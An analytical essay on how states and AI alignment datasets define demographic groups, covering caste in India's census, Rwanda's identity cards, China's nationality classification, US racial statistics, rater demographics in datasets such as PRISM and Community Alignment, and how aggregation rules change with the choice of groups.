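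From 1951, independent India's census stopped counting most castes. It recorded only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official names for groups with special constitutional protection, most of them formerly "untouchable" or tribal communities. Chandramouli describes this as an attempt to foster common citizenship. But governments also reserved jobs and university places for Other Backward Classes (OBC), and officials had to estimate the size of this group from the 1931 census. *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* (Sharma, 2026) describes OBC as a policy and administrative category shaped in large part by caste. Caste remained central to Indian politics even though most castes went uncounted for more than seventy years. This is hardly a clean test of whether official categories create groups, because the state continued to distribute benefits by caste.

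The current census will end the gap. The government formally announced a caste question on 14 August 2026, and census takers began work in the snow-bound Himalayan areas in September. The rest of the country follows in 2027, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026). Census takers write down whatever caste the person states rather than choosing from a preset list. Ranjan's *Census 2027* (2026) reports that the opposition Congress party calls this method "deliberately flawed".

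An earlier survey shows why the method worries statisticians. In 2011 the government also let people state their caste freely, and Chandramouli says it received several hundred thousand different entries, including surnames, clans, occupations and variant spellings. It never published the caste results. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, told Ranjan he would have preferred a single question with four options: Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, OBC and other. That would produce clean data, but mostly about categories the government created. With the open question, people choose their own names, and the officials who later sort the answers decide which names belong together. Sen's question would still leave disputes, because the central government and the states keep different OBC lists.

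### Identity cards in Rwanda

Rwanda is the usual example of how dangerous an official category can become. Belgium, which then ruled the country, held a census in the early 1930s and issued identity cards that stated whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Children took their father's category. The cards made it much harder to move between groups. Previously, a family that gained cattle and powerful patrons could gradually become Tutsi, and one that lost them could become Hutu.

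The Belgians also gave Tutsi nearly all the positions of power. In 1959, 43 of the 45 chiefs were Tutsi, although only about 15% of the population was. Hutu parties took control around independence in 1962, and the new governments kept the cards and used them to limit the number of Tutsi in schools and public jobs. In 1994, Hutu extremists organised a genocide that killed at least half a million Tutsi. Militiamen at roadblocks demanded people's cards and killed those whose cards read "Tutsi".

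However, the division was political before the identity cards existed. The historian Jan Vansina, in *Antecedents to Modern Rwanda* (2004), traces its hardening to the late nineteenth century, when the royal court imposed a humiliating form of forced labour on Hutu farmers and exempted Tutsi. Hutu rebelled against Tutsi chiefs in the 1890s, before Europeans governed the country. On this account, the Belgians fixed each person's place in a division that was already worsening.

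The cards clearly helped the killers identify strangers, but the killing may not have depended on them, since people in the villages usually knew who their Tutsi neighbours were. In neighbouring Burundi, which has the same three groups, the government discouraged any talk of ethnicity, but a Tutsi-led army still killed perhaps 100,000 Hutu or more in 1972.

Rwanda's government removed ethnicity from identity cards after the genocide and now teaches that everyone is simply Rwandan. In *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand compared people who got clear government radio reception with people whose reception was blocked by hills. Those with good reception thought less in ethnic terms and trusted members of the other group more. So a state may be able to soften a division as well as harden it. But Rwanda did this through propaganda and laws under which people can be imprisoned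 for talking about ethnicity, and few other countries would want to copy that.

### China's 56 nationalities

When China held its first modern census in 1953–54, officials let people state their own nationality, and people gave more than 400 names. Over 200 of these came from Yunnan, a province in the south-west. The Communist government had promised nationalities representation in the new national legislature, so it needed a much shorter list.

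In 1954 the Chinese government sent a team of linguists and ethnologists to Yunnan, and within months they had reduced the province's list of ethnic names to about 25. The historian Thomas Mullaney shows in *Coming to Terms with the Nation* (2011) that they relied heavily on a language classification by Henry Davies, a British army officer who had travelled there around 1900. The researchers sometimes merged peoples who did not regard themselves as one nationality, if they judged that they could become one. They also tried to persuade local representatives to accept the merger. The national list reached its present 56 groups, including the Han majority, in 1979.

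The government then built institutions around the list. It created autonomous regions and counties, published books in minority languages, and printed each person's nationality on the identity card. Minorities had easier access to universities and more freedom to have a second child, and people responded to these benefits, as they had in Punjab. The number of registered Manchus rose from 4.3 million in 1982 to 9.8 million in 1990, far more than births could explain. Manchu ancestry had also lost some of its old stigma.

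China is better evidence than India or Rwanda that a state can create a new group, because many of the peoples it merged had given officials separate names only a year or two earlier. Listing the new groups would probably not have been enough to create them, but schools, local governments and officials used the same 56 categories for decades, and people had few opportunities to organise under any other name.

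### The same two peoples in Zambia and Malawi

In all three countries the state counted people, ranked them and distributed benefits at about the same time, so it is hard to tell what the categories did on their own. Daniel Posner's *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004) uses a comparison to separate the existence of a division from its political importance. Colonial administrators drew the border between Zambia and Malawi through the lands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas. Posner documents that the cultural differences between them are the same on both sides. But they are political allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi.

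Posner attributes this to the size of each group relative to the country. If a people makes up 30% of voters, a politician who wins nearly all of them is well on the way to power, and so has reason to appeal to them as a people and to warn them about their rivals. If they make up only 5%, the politician needs a wider coalition. Malawi is a small country in which Chewas and Tumbukas are both large groups, and in its 1994 election they mostly supported different parties. Zambia has many more peoples, and politicians there appeal to Chewas and Tumbukas together as Easterners.

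The division matters more in one country than the other, even though the names and cultural differences are the same in both, which counts against the view that categories create conflict by themselves. But this is only one pair of countries, and other differences between them may matter. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for three decades, favoured the Chewas and made their language the national one, so his policies may explain some of the hostility. Posner could reply that Banda had a reason to favour the Chewas only because there were so many of them.

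The state's earlier decisions also affect political competition. In an article on the colonial origins of Zambia's language groups, Posner describes how the Bemba-speaking community came to dominate the country's politics. Before colonial rule, Bemba speakers were less than a tenth of the population and lived more than a hundred miles from the future railway line. The policies of the colonial government, the missionaries and the mining companies consolidated many small language communities into a few large ones, and Bemba speakers came to dominate the mining towns. So the state can influence which groups are large enough to compete, and competition then decides which of them matter at a given time. Most of that influence came from schools, missions and jobs, and much less from counting people.

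### Categories are not yet groups

In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker uses the term "groupism" for the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as solid, sharply bounded things that have interests and act. A group in the full sense is a set of people who deal with one another, recognise one another as members, feel some solidarity and can act together. A category is only a way of sorting people, though a group might form from it. It is easy to move from "the census lists Asians" to "Asians want" without noticing that the first refers to a category and the second assumes a group.

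Brubaker proposes asking how much "groupness" a category has at a particular time. Groupness can rise sharply during a crisis and fall afterwards, or never develop despite activists' efforts. Leaders who speak for "the Serbs" or "the Hutu" are often trying to create the unity they describe. Brubaker doesn't blame them, because that is their job, but he thinks researchers should explain how this works and avoid talking the same way. He also says that race can be real and powerful even if races don't exist, because employers, officials and neighbours act on racial categories.

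Brubaker's distinction between categories and groups helps explain the historical cases, in which the British census supplied categories and caste associations turned some of them into groups. The distinction also applies to surveys. If 60% of the Asian Americans in a sample support a policy, that is a fact about a category. It doesn't show that Asian Americans share a position, or that the other 40% are atypical. Letting people choose their own category doesn't make it a group, since strangers who tick the same box still don't interact with one another.

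### The argument for not classifying people by race

The argument for ending official racial classification has three premises: official categories harden divisions, this hardening does harm, and the benefits of counting can be gained in other ways. If the third premise is false, the case for stopping is no longer simple, because the harm has to be weighed against the benefits that would be lost.

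#### Whether categories harden divisions

American critics rely mainly on the history of Directive 15. Bernstein, a law professor, argues in *Racial "Box-Checking" and the Administrative State* (2024) that the identities "Hispanic" and "Asian American" barely existed in 1977 and are now mainstream, while identities the directive left out, such as "Chicano" and "Italian American", have fallen into disuse. Bernstein thinks researchers spread the official categories further. A study of school results in Florida, for example, has to use federal data that combine Cubans, Puerto Ricans, Mexicans and Venezuelans. Gonzalez, in *Freeing People From the Left Starts With the U.S. Census* (2024), goes further and claims that the census creates groups and activists then instil grievances in them.

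The timing fits, but there were other causes. Students and activists were promoting the name "Asian American" in the late 1960s, before the directive existed, and Gonzalez himself says that activists fought for these categories for years before officials gave in. Immigration from Asia and Latin America also grew quickly in the same decades. The new identities have not fully replaced the old ones, either. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of Hispanic adults said they most often described themselves by their family's country of origin, and 39% as Hispanic or Latino. Gonzalez notes that successful Mexican Americans often stop identifying as Mexican. He gives this as a reason to distrust the data, but it also shows that people can leave an official category.

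In The Free Press, the writer Michael Lind points out that the law has kept religion off the US census since 1976, while race stays on it, and he finds the official racial categories arbitrary. Religious identity has remained important in American politics without an official count, and caste has likewise persisted in India without one.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that official categories create the groups they count. Official categories can strengthen some identities and merge others, especially when land, jobs or school places depend on them. They rarely create a division where none existed, and divisions can last a long time without them.

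#### Whether the hardening does harm

The harm can be extreme, as in Rwanda, but American critics have milder effects in mind. In the interview *Racial Classification in America*, by Klutsey and Bernstein, Bernstein argues that people who identify strongly with a racial group seldom use that identity to help other groups, so encouraging it risks conflict. He offers this as a general lesson of history and social psychology but does not measure the effect of American forms.

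His stronger examples concern categories used for purposes they don't fit. OMB warned that the 1977 list was not scientific and was not a basis for deciding who qualifies for government programmes, but agencies and universities soon used it for scientific purposes and to decide eligibility. In 1995 the Small Business Administration accepted a Sephardic Jewish applicant as Hispanic because his ancestors had fled Spain centuries earlier. In medicine, a company can meet a requirement to include African Americans by recruiting Somali immigrants in Minneapolis, whose results may not generalise to most Black patients.

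Such cases are good reasons to change the categories, but they do not show that the government should have none. Bernstein partly agrees, since he wants more detailed data in many areas and suggests different lists for different purposes. His model is the FBI's hate crime statistics, which cover 29 groups, including Mormons. Critics who think the categories are too crude may want the opposite reform from those who think they are too powerful, because a longer list would be less crude but would give official recognition to more identities.

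Categories also help people make claims, as when Mexican American organisations pressed for a census count. Bernstein explains that civil rights officials in the 1950s and 1960s avoided asking people about their ethnicity, so they counted only the minorities they could recognise by sight. Catholics and Jews also faced discrimination, but officials could not easily count them, and the resulting categories closely resembled those in the old discriminatory laws. When officials avoid asking people about their ethnicity, they can therefore end up still assigning it for them.

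#### Whether there are other ways to get the benefits

France comes closest to putting the argument into practice. Its constitution promises equality without distinction of origin, race or religion, and a 1978 law forbids collecting data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a measure that would have made it easier to collect such data for research, though it still allowed researchers to collect objective facts such as birthplace. This caution comes partly from the Second World War. In 1940 the Paris police compiled a card file of Jews and later used it to arrest people for deportation to the death camps.

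French researchers mostly work with birthplace and nationality. A large official survey, *Trajectoires et Origines*, also asks where people's parents were born, so it can compare the children of Algerian immigrants with other French people. This method becomes less informative with each generation. Someone whose great-grandparents came from Senegal will appear in the data as a person of French descent, even if employers still treat her as an outsider.

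Researchers can detect discrimination without official categories by sending employers pairs of similar applications under different names and comparing the replies. In *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (2019), Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 97 such experiments on hiring from nine countries. Discrimination against non-white applicants was highest in France, followed by Sweden, neither of which records race. Rates were lower in the United States, which records race, and in Germany, which does not. The comparison cannot show what causes the differences, but it does not support the hope that discrimination will fade if the state stops counting people by race.

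An experiment of this kind measures how employers behave on average, but enforcing the law usually requires figures for a particular place. In a voting rights case, lawyers have to know how many members of a minority live in each part of a district before they can argue that a map divides them unfairly. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Census Bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints and win such cases. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, also uses the data in fair housing and lending cases, and says the Bureau itself admits that no comparably adequate substitute exists. Both organisations litigate with these data and have an interest in keeping them, but Bernstein, who wants a general "separation of race and state", concedes that proving officials suppressed Mexican American votes in a Texas border town requires knowing how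 many Hispanic people live there.

Public health has a similar problem with denominators. In 2023 heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 white Americans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Yet the age-adjusted death rate is 21% higher among Black Americans. White Americans are older on average, so dividing deaths by total population would make the white rate higher. Adjusting for age requires a count of each group at each age.

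Gonzalez replies that family background, education and personal choices explain more of the differences between groups than race does. He may be right about some differences, but researchers need data on both race and education to find out. He also mentions that the sociologist Nathan Glazer, who came to oppose racial statistics, made an exception for Black Americans because of the long history of discrimination against them. Gonzalez would drop even this exception, partly because the country has since elected a Black president, but an election result is weak evidence about racial differences in heart disease or hiring.

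The claim that the benefits are available in other ways is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Surveys and experiments can replace some official statistics at the national level, but they are a poor substitute for the local figures that the 2026 proposal to drop race from the US census would weaken. The case against classification is stronger where an agency uses a category to decide who gets a benefit, or puts it on an identity card, because people then have the most reason to change their answers and officials have the most power to misuse them. Anonymous statistics carry less of this risk, although the Paris card file shows that records with names attached can outlast their original purpose.

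### Whether AI systems could start a loop

A language model that answers according to a user's group could in principle make the group's members more alike through a feedback loop. Developers choose a list of groups, and the model gives each group the answers its members are supposed to want. Users adjust to what they receive, and developers train the next model on their later conversations. The original label would then look more accurate than it was when developers chose it.

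There is good evidence that the label changes the output. The persona system of Wu and colleagues depends on this effect, and the changes can follow stereotypes. There is also some evidence that output can change people. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned that way. The experiment didn't involve group labels and measured opinions only in the short term.

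An older experiment on advertising comes closer to Hacking's idea. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek told some participants that an advertiser had chosen them based on their browsing. Those who saw an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product came to see themselves as more environmentally conscious. The effect depended on a plausible link between the advertisement and the person's past behaviour. This fits the historical cases, in which official categories worked best on divisions people already recognised.

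The rest of the loop is conjecture, because nobody seems to have followed the users of a group-conditioned chatbot for long enough to see whether their identities changed, and then checked whether the change reached a later model. The effect may well be weaker than in Punjab or China, because users often don't know that the system has labelled them, and an ordinary chatbot does not distribute land or university places. A system that used the same labels to screen job applicants or assess benefit claims would give people a much stronger reason to adapt.

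A different kind of feedback could occur without any change in people. If developers generate thousands of opinions for "older Hispanic women" and later models learn from them, the models' picture of the group could drift even if the women's own opinions stay the same. Developers could detect this by comparing the models with fresh answers from members of the group. Detecting looping in Hacking's sense requires a longer test. Researchers would randomly assign users to receive either group-conditioned or ordinary answers for several months, and ask all of them how they describe themselves before and after.

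## Where alignment projects take their groups from

Most researchers who want a model to reflect different groups start from a dataset that already contains a list of groups. Five datasets are especially prominent in research on pluralistic alignment, and their lists come from pollsters, census offices, a recruitment platform and the researchers' own coding.

Two of the five datasets turn opinion surveys into tests for language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, built from American polls, and *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, built from international ones. The other three record how people rated chatbot responses. They are PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and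 colleagues, 2024); DICES, from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo and colleagues, most of them at Google, 2023); and Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026).

| Dataset | Groups | Who chose the list | Who placed people | Merged or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 60 US groups on 12 attributes | Pew Research Center; the researchers selected the attributes | Respondents, by answering Pew's questions | Multiracial and American Indian people share "Other" |
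| GlobalOpinionQA | Countries and territories | The survey organisations, by where they worked | The survey organisations, by place of interview | All groups within a country |
| PRISM | Ethnicity and religion in participants' own words, plus standard demographics | Participants, then the researchers | Participants, then the researchers | Indigenous and Arab participants share "Other" |
| DICES | Gender, age, race or ethnicity, and country | The researchers | Raters, then the researchers | Detailed racial answers became five groups |
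| Community Alignment | Age, gender, and a different ethnicity list for each of five countries | The researchers, from censuses or substitutes | Apparently the raters | Education, as a target for balancing |

### Groups that come with a survey

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of US adults overall and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. The groups correspond to the answer options for 12 of Pew's background questions.

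Santurkar and colleagues give good reasons for relying on Pew. Experts choose the topics and test the wording, and Pew recruits people from a random sample of home addresses and provides tablets to some households without internet access. These are reasons to trust the questions and the sample, but they don't show that Pew's groups are the right ones for judging a chatbot.

The list is much finer for some attributes than for others, with 12 options for religion and five for race (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other). Santurkar and colleagues could discover that every model they tested represented Mormons poorly because Pew lists Mormons separately, but they could not have discovered this about American Indians, whom Pew groups under "Other". Non-Hispanic people who report being both Black and white are also in "Other", since Pew normally counts people as white, Black or Asian only if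 they report a single race. People who report being Hispanic are counted as Hispanic whatever their race, as they were on the forms of American schools and employers.

GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Its groups are the places where those organisations conducted interviews, including some that are not sovereign states, such as Puerto Rico and Hong Kong. In some countries Pew interviewed only part of the population, mainly in cities, and the dataset labels these samples as non-national.

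Countries are easy to define as groups but may not be very informative. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov ask 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between chatbot responses that expressed different values, such as religious and traditional ones or more secular ones. Preferences varied a great deal within each country but only slightly between countries. The prompts were everyday requests such as travel advice, so countries may well differ more on abortion or immigration. For ordinary chatbot use, though, the result suggests that a model tuned to a national average would serve many of that country's people badly.

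### Groups coded from people's own descriptions

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked them to describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, reasoning that no fixed list could cover how people identify across cultures. The participants then rated responses from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations.

The researchers still needed groups for the statistical analysis, so they read the descriptions and assigned each to a broader category. This combines self-identification with ascription, since the participants chose the words and the researchers decided which words belonged together. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that categories like "Other" have "limited or flawed real-world meaning", because theirs contains both people who identify as Indigenous and people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab. They also grouped participants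 by region of birth, and 94% of the people in their Middle East group are from Israel. PRISM's results for the Middle East therefore mostly describe Israelis, and its results for "Other" cannot be attributed to Arabs either.

Official categories also entered PRISM through recruitment. For the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues used the recruitment platform Prolific to obtain samples that matched simplified census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific offered such samples only for these two countries. A British participant could thus have one ethnicity on Prolific's list, another in her own description, and a third in the researchers' coding. The dataset includes the original descriptions, so anyone can recode them.

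DICES collects many people's judgments of whether the same chatbot conversation is safe, with raters from the United States and India. In the part of the dataset that uses only American raters, they reported their own race, and the researchers grouped the answers into Asian, Black, Latino, white and multiracial. DICES also keeps both the original answers and the grouped ones. A person with a Black and a white parent would be "multiracial" in DICES and "Other" in OpinionQA, so a finding about either category may not hold in the other dataset.

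### What "ethnicity" means in Community Alignment

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Zhang and colleagues wanted the raters in each country to match a target distribution of ethnic groups, which they took from the census "or the best available alternative". Only some of the countries publish one, and the resulting lists of groups describe different things.

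| Country | "Ethnicity" groups | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | White, Brown/Mixed, Black, Yellow, Indigenous | Colour or race, as in the Brazilian census, where "Yellow" means East Asian descent |
| France | Non-immigrant, immigrant | Migration |
| India | Indo-Aryan, Dravidian, Other | Language family |
| Italy | Italian, foreign national | Citizenship |
| United States | White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Other | Race and Hispanic origin |

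France publishes no official figures on race or ethnicity, so the project used immigration status. French statisticians count a person as an immigrant if she was born abroad as a foreigner, even if she later became a French citizen. A Belgian who moved to Paris last year is therefore an immigrant, but a woman born in Lyon to Algerian parents is not, so the dataset would combine her answers with those of people whose families have lived in France for centuries. These labels would mostly fail to reveal whether a model served French people of North African descent badly.

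Zhang and colleagues could have used a better substitute in France by asking where participants' parents were born. France's statistics office estimates how many residents have an immigrant parent, so they could have set a target for this group. They acknowledge that their substitutes may leave some groups underrepresented. In their YouGov survey, they matched race only in the United States.

The Indian list also fits poorly, because it groups people by language family. This separates most northern Indians from most southern ones but ignores caste and religion, which matter at least as much in Indian politics. The five lists measure such different things that an analysis comparing "the effect of ethnicity" across the countries would be comparing migration with citizenship and skin colour.

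The target is also a mixture of two populations. For age, gender and education, the project aimed to match people who use generative AI in each country. It had no such figures for ethnicity, so there it aimed to match the whole national population. If some ethnic groups use generative AI more than others, the combined target does not accurately describe either population.

Zhang and colleagues had difficulty recruiting people to fit their targets. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The team ran a second round of recruitment and then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. They gave up on balancing education, partly because everyone had to know some English so that the vendor could check their written explanations. In the balanced Brazilian subset, 73% had completed post-secondary education, far above the national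 share. About two of the 575 people in that subset were Indigenous, which is roughly proportionate but far too few to draw any conclusions about Indigenous Brazilians.

### Which groups studies test against

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026. Only 29 stated both what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments defined success, and then tested the model against those judgments.

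Some of the 29 papers tested more than one combination of an objective and a human reference, so Wu and Bodhwani count 38 combinations. Of these, 17 use countries or regions, 14 use subgroups such as age or religious groups, and 7 use a whole population. Counted by paper, the totals are 14, 11 and 7, with three papers counted in two categories.

Countries may be the most common grouping partly because the data are easy to get. At least three other works among the 29 use GlobalOpinionQA as a test. Wu and Bodhwani warn that benchmarks with different names can share the same survey sources. Several papers can therefore appear to confirm each other while relying on the same respondents and the same list of groups.

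The counts depend on strict rules, which exclude even PRISM and Community Alignment. Only one person coded the papers, and the search followed citations and keywords instead of a fixed database query. The counts treat a study of men and women the same as one of small, precisely defined communities. Wu and Bodhwani also didn't record where each study got its list of groups or whether it gave a reason for the choice, so their survey doesn't measure how often alignment researchers justify their categories.

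### Whether different raters produce a different model

Balancing raters is worthwhile only if it affects the model. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether it does on PRISM, using sortition, the kind of lottery that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to select members.

Quotas were set so that a panel of PRISM participants would resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The targets for religion came from Pew, and the rest came from the American Community Survey. Each group's share could differ from its target by up to a tenth of the target, and the largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 people. "Other" and "Prefer not to say" had no quotas, so participants whom PRISM had coded as "Other" had no guaranteed representation.

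Many panels could satisfy the quotas, so the researchers used an algorithm that builds a lottery over these panels and maximizes the lowest chance of selection any individual has. They drew one panel from the lottery and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model on its ratings. For comparison, they trained three other versions on different selections of PRISM data and included the original model without this training.

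| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |
| None | – | – | 5 |

The ranking reflects how well each model's answers fit a constitution of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons and the model trained on the US sample in 57.6%. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0%. The order was the same for smaller models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

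Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness improves the model. Their own mathematics makes this harder to accept. Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s chance of selection, $L_i$ the average training loss on that rater's comparisons, and $k$ the panel size of 145. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, the loss that training on a panel minimises is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{panel}}] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = L_{\text{weighted}}$$

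The weighted model is therefore meant to reflect the same demographic mix as the panel model. If that mix explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well, but it barely beat the unweighted one. Most of the panel's advantage probably comes from something other than demographics.

The panel model may have ranked first by luck, since the researchers trained on a single panel and another draw might have ranked lower. Repetition could also explain the ranking. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times, the US-sample model about 12 times, and the other two twice. Models that repeated their data more ranked higher. Sana and colleagues partly checked for this by retraining the top two models for fewer steps, and the order stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps. A model trained on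 145 raters drawn at random would be a better check, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

It is also odd that the panel beat the US sample on principles chosen by Americans, because only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part through PRISM's US study. The others helped fill American quotas from abroad, so a Black participant in London could represent Black Americans. However, the panel matched the US population on more attributes than the US sample did, as PRISM matched that sample only on age, gender and ethnicity.

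The experiment is good evidence that a different set of raters produces a noticeably different model, but weak evidence that matching census categories makes the model better. The fairest test of census matching compares the weighted and unweighted models, which used the same ratings. The gain there was two percentage points above an even split, and it may have another cause, since the weighting also stopped people who had rated more responses from having more influence.

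### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders could not repeat this experiment on a commercial model, because the large AI companies publish so little about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The developers mostly explained how raters compared responses and gave few details about how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also found that recent documentation tends to leave out how developers collected human feedback. The review covers documents up to September 2025, so it may miss later improvements.

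The OpenAI paper *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a predecessor of ChatGPT that learned from about 40 contractors. Nineteen answered a voluntary demographic survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Just over half chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, more than the Filipinos can account for. The published list has no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi raters probably chose the nearest label. Readers can notice this only because the survey had a separate question about nationality.

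The number of raters matters as well as their backgrounds. Anthropic's early public dataset on helpful and harmless responses, which many researchers still use, had 115 raters. According to Zhang and colleagues, 28 of them produced most of the comparisons. With so few people, the demographic percentages describe individuals more than groups.

OpenAI published the general make-up of the 1,000 people in its 2025 collective alignment project, but they are not the raters who produce its everyday training data. Even full disclosure about raters would not show every influence on their ratings. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers or clients often decide which values raters should prioritise. Developers also increasingly use models, which have no demographics to report, to judge responses.

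### Racial categories in research on algorithmic fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether automated decisions treat groups unequally, faced the same questions some years earlier. Their most famous case concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer disputed the analysis, and hundreds of papers have since used ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida.

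Those records list defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. The list closely resembles the federal one in Directive 15, but it treats Hispanic as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, did not know how the county had classified people. Defendants might have stated their own race, or officers might have judged it by sight. The paper also reports that, according to the sociologist Pamela Oliver, a person's recorded race in Wisconsin can change between records within a single jurisdiction. If that also happened in Broward County, some of the measured difference between Black and white defendants depends on who filled in the form.

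The paper concludes that fairness researchers had mostly not questioned their racial categories. It names two exceptions. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software by skin tone because they considered racial labels too unstable. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes criticised the field for taking racial statistics at face value.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs analysed 60 papers from the field's leading conference between 2018 and 2020. They found that researchers seldom justified their racial categories and used inconsistent ideas of race, sometimes within one paper. Many categories followed American anti-discrimination law, but computer science conventions had just as much influence. For example, a researcher who wants to compare a new method with older ones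 usually has to keep the groups in the dataset used to test the older methods.

By that standard, PRISM and Community Alignment are an improvement, because both explain where their categories came from and what is wrong with them. But those explanations are mostly in appendices, and a developer can download the data and use the labels without reading the explanations.

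## How the choice of groups changes what a model learns

Group labels in a dataset do not determine how much each group should count. To get one training target or answer from several groups, a developer needs an aggregation rule, and many such rules give different results depending on how the groups are divided.

For example, suppose group A is 60% of a population, and 70% of its members approve of some policy. Group B is 25% of the population, and 40% of its members approve. Group C is the remaining 15%, and 20% of its members approve.

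### Three aggregation rules

Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population, $a_g$ the share of its members who approve, and $K$ the number of groups. Population weighting counts each group in proportion to its size:

$$\sum_g w_g a_g = 0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.55$$

The answer is 55% under any partition, because the sum counts every approver exactly once. Wu and Bodhwani note that the formula works only if the groups cover everyone and do not overlap. With an "alone or in combination" count, the sum would include some people twice.

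Equal weighting gives every group the same influence, whatever its size:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_g a_g = \frac{0.70 + 0.40 + 0.20}{3} \approx 0.433$$

Regrouping the same people can change the average even if nobody changes their mind. If B and C are merged, the new group makes up 40% of the population and has 32.5% approval, so equal weighting gives (70 + 32.5)/2, or 51.25%. If A is instead split into two identical halves, the average becomes (70 + 70 + 40 + 20)/4, or 50%.

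Maximin picks the option under which the worst-off group does best:

$$\max_{y} \, \min_{g} \, u_g(y)$$

Here $u_g(y)$, which measures how well group $g$ does under option $y$, is the share of the group who get their way. If the policy goes ahead, that share is 70% in A, 40% in B and 20% in C. If it doesn't, the shares are 30%, 60% and 80%. The worst-off group gets 20% under approval and 30% under rejection, so maximin rejects the policy. If B and C are merged into one group, the worst-off group gets 32.5% under approval and 30% under rejection, so maximin approves it.

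| Groups | Population weighting | Equal weighting | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55% | 43.3% | Reject (20% v 30%) |
| A, B and C merged | 55% | 51.25% | Approve (32.5% v 30%) |
| A in two identical halves, B, C | 55% | 50% | Reject (20% v 30%) |
| A in halves with 90% and 50% approval, B, C | 55% | 50% | Approve (20% v 10%) |

Splitting a group into identical parts changes the result under equal weighting but can't change it under maximin, because the lowest number stays the same. Merging groups can hide the worst-off one, as when C's 20% is averaged into a combined 32.5%.

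The last row shows that splitting a group can also change the result under maximin, if the parts differ. Rejection would now leave only 10% of A's keener half with the result they want, so that half becomes the worst-off group and the maximin result is to approve the policy. Anyone who wants a particular outcome therefore has a reason to look for a subgroup that strongly favors it and to get that subgroup onto the list.

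A chatbot can vary its answers, which a legislature usually cannot do. If it supports the policy in half of its conversations and opposes it in the other half, every group gets its way half the time. Any move away from an even split makes either A or C worse off, so the even split is the maximin choice whether or not B and C are merged. The reversal in the table happens only when the model has to take the same side every time.

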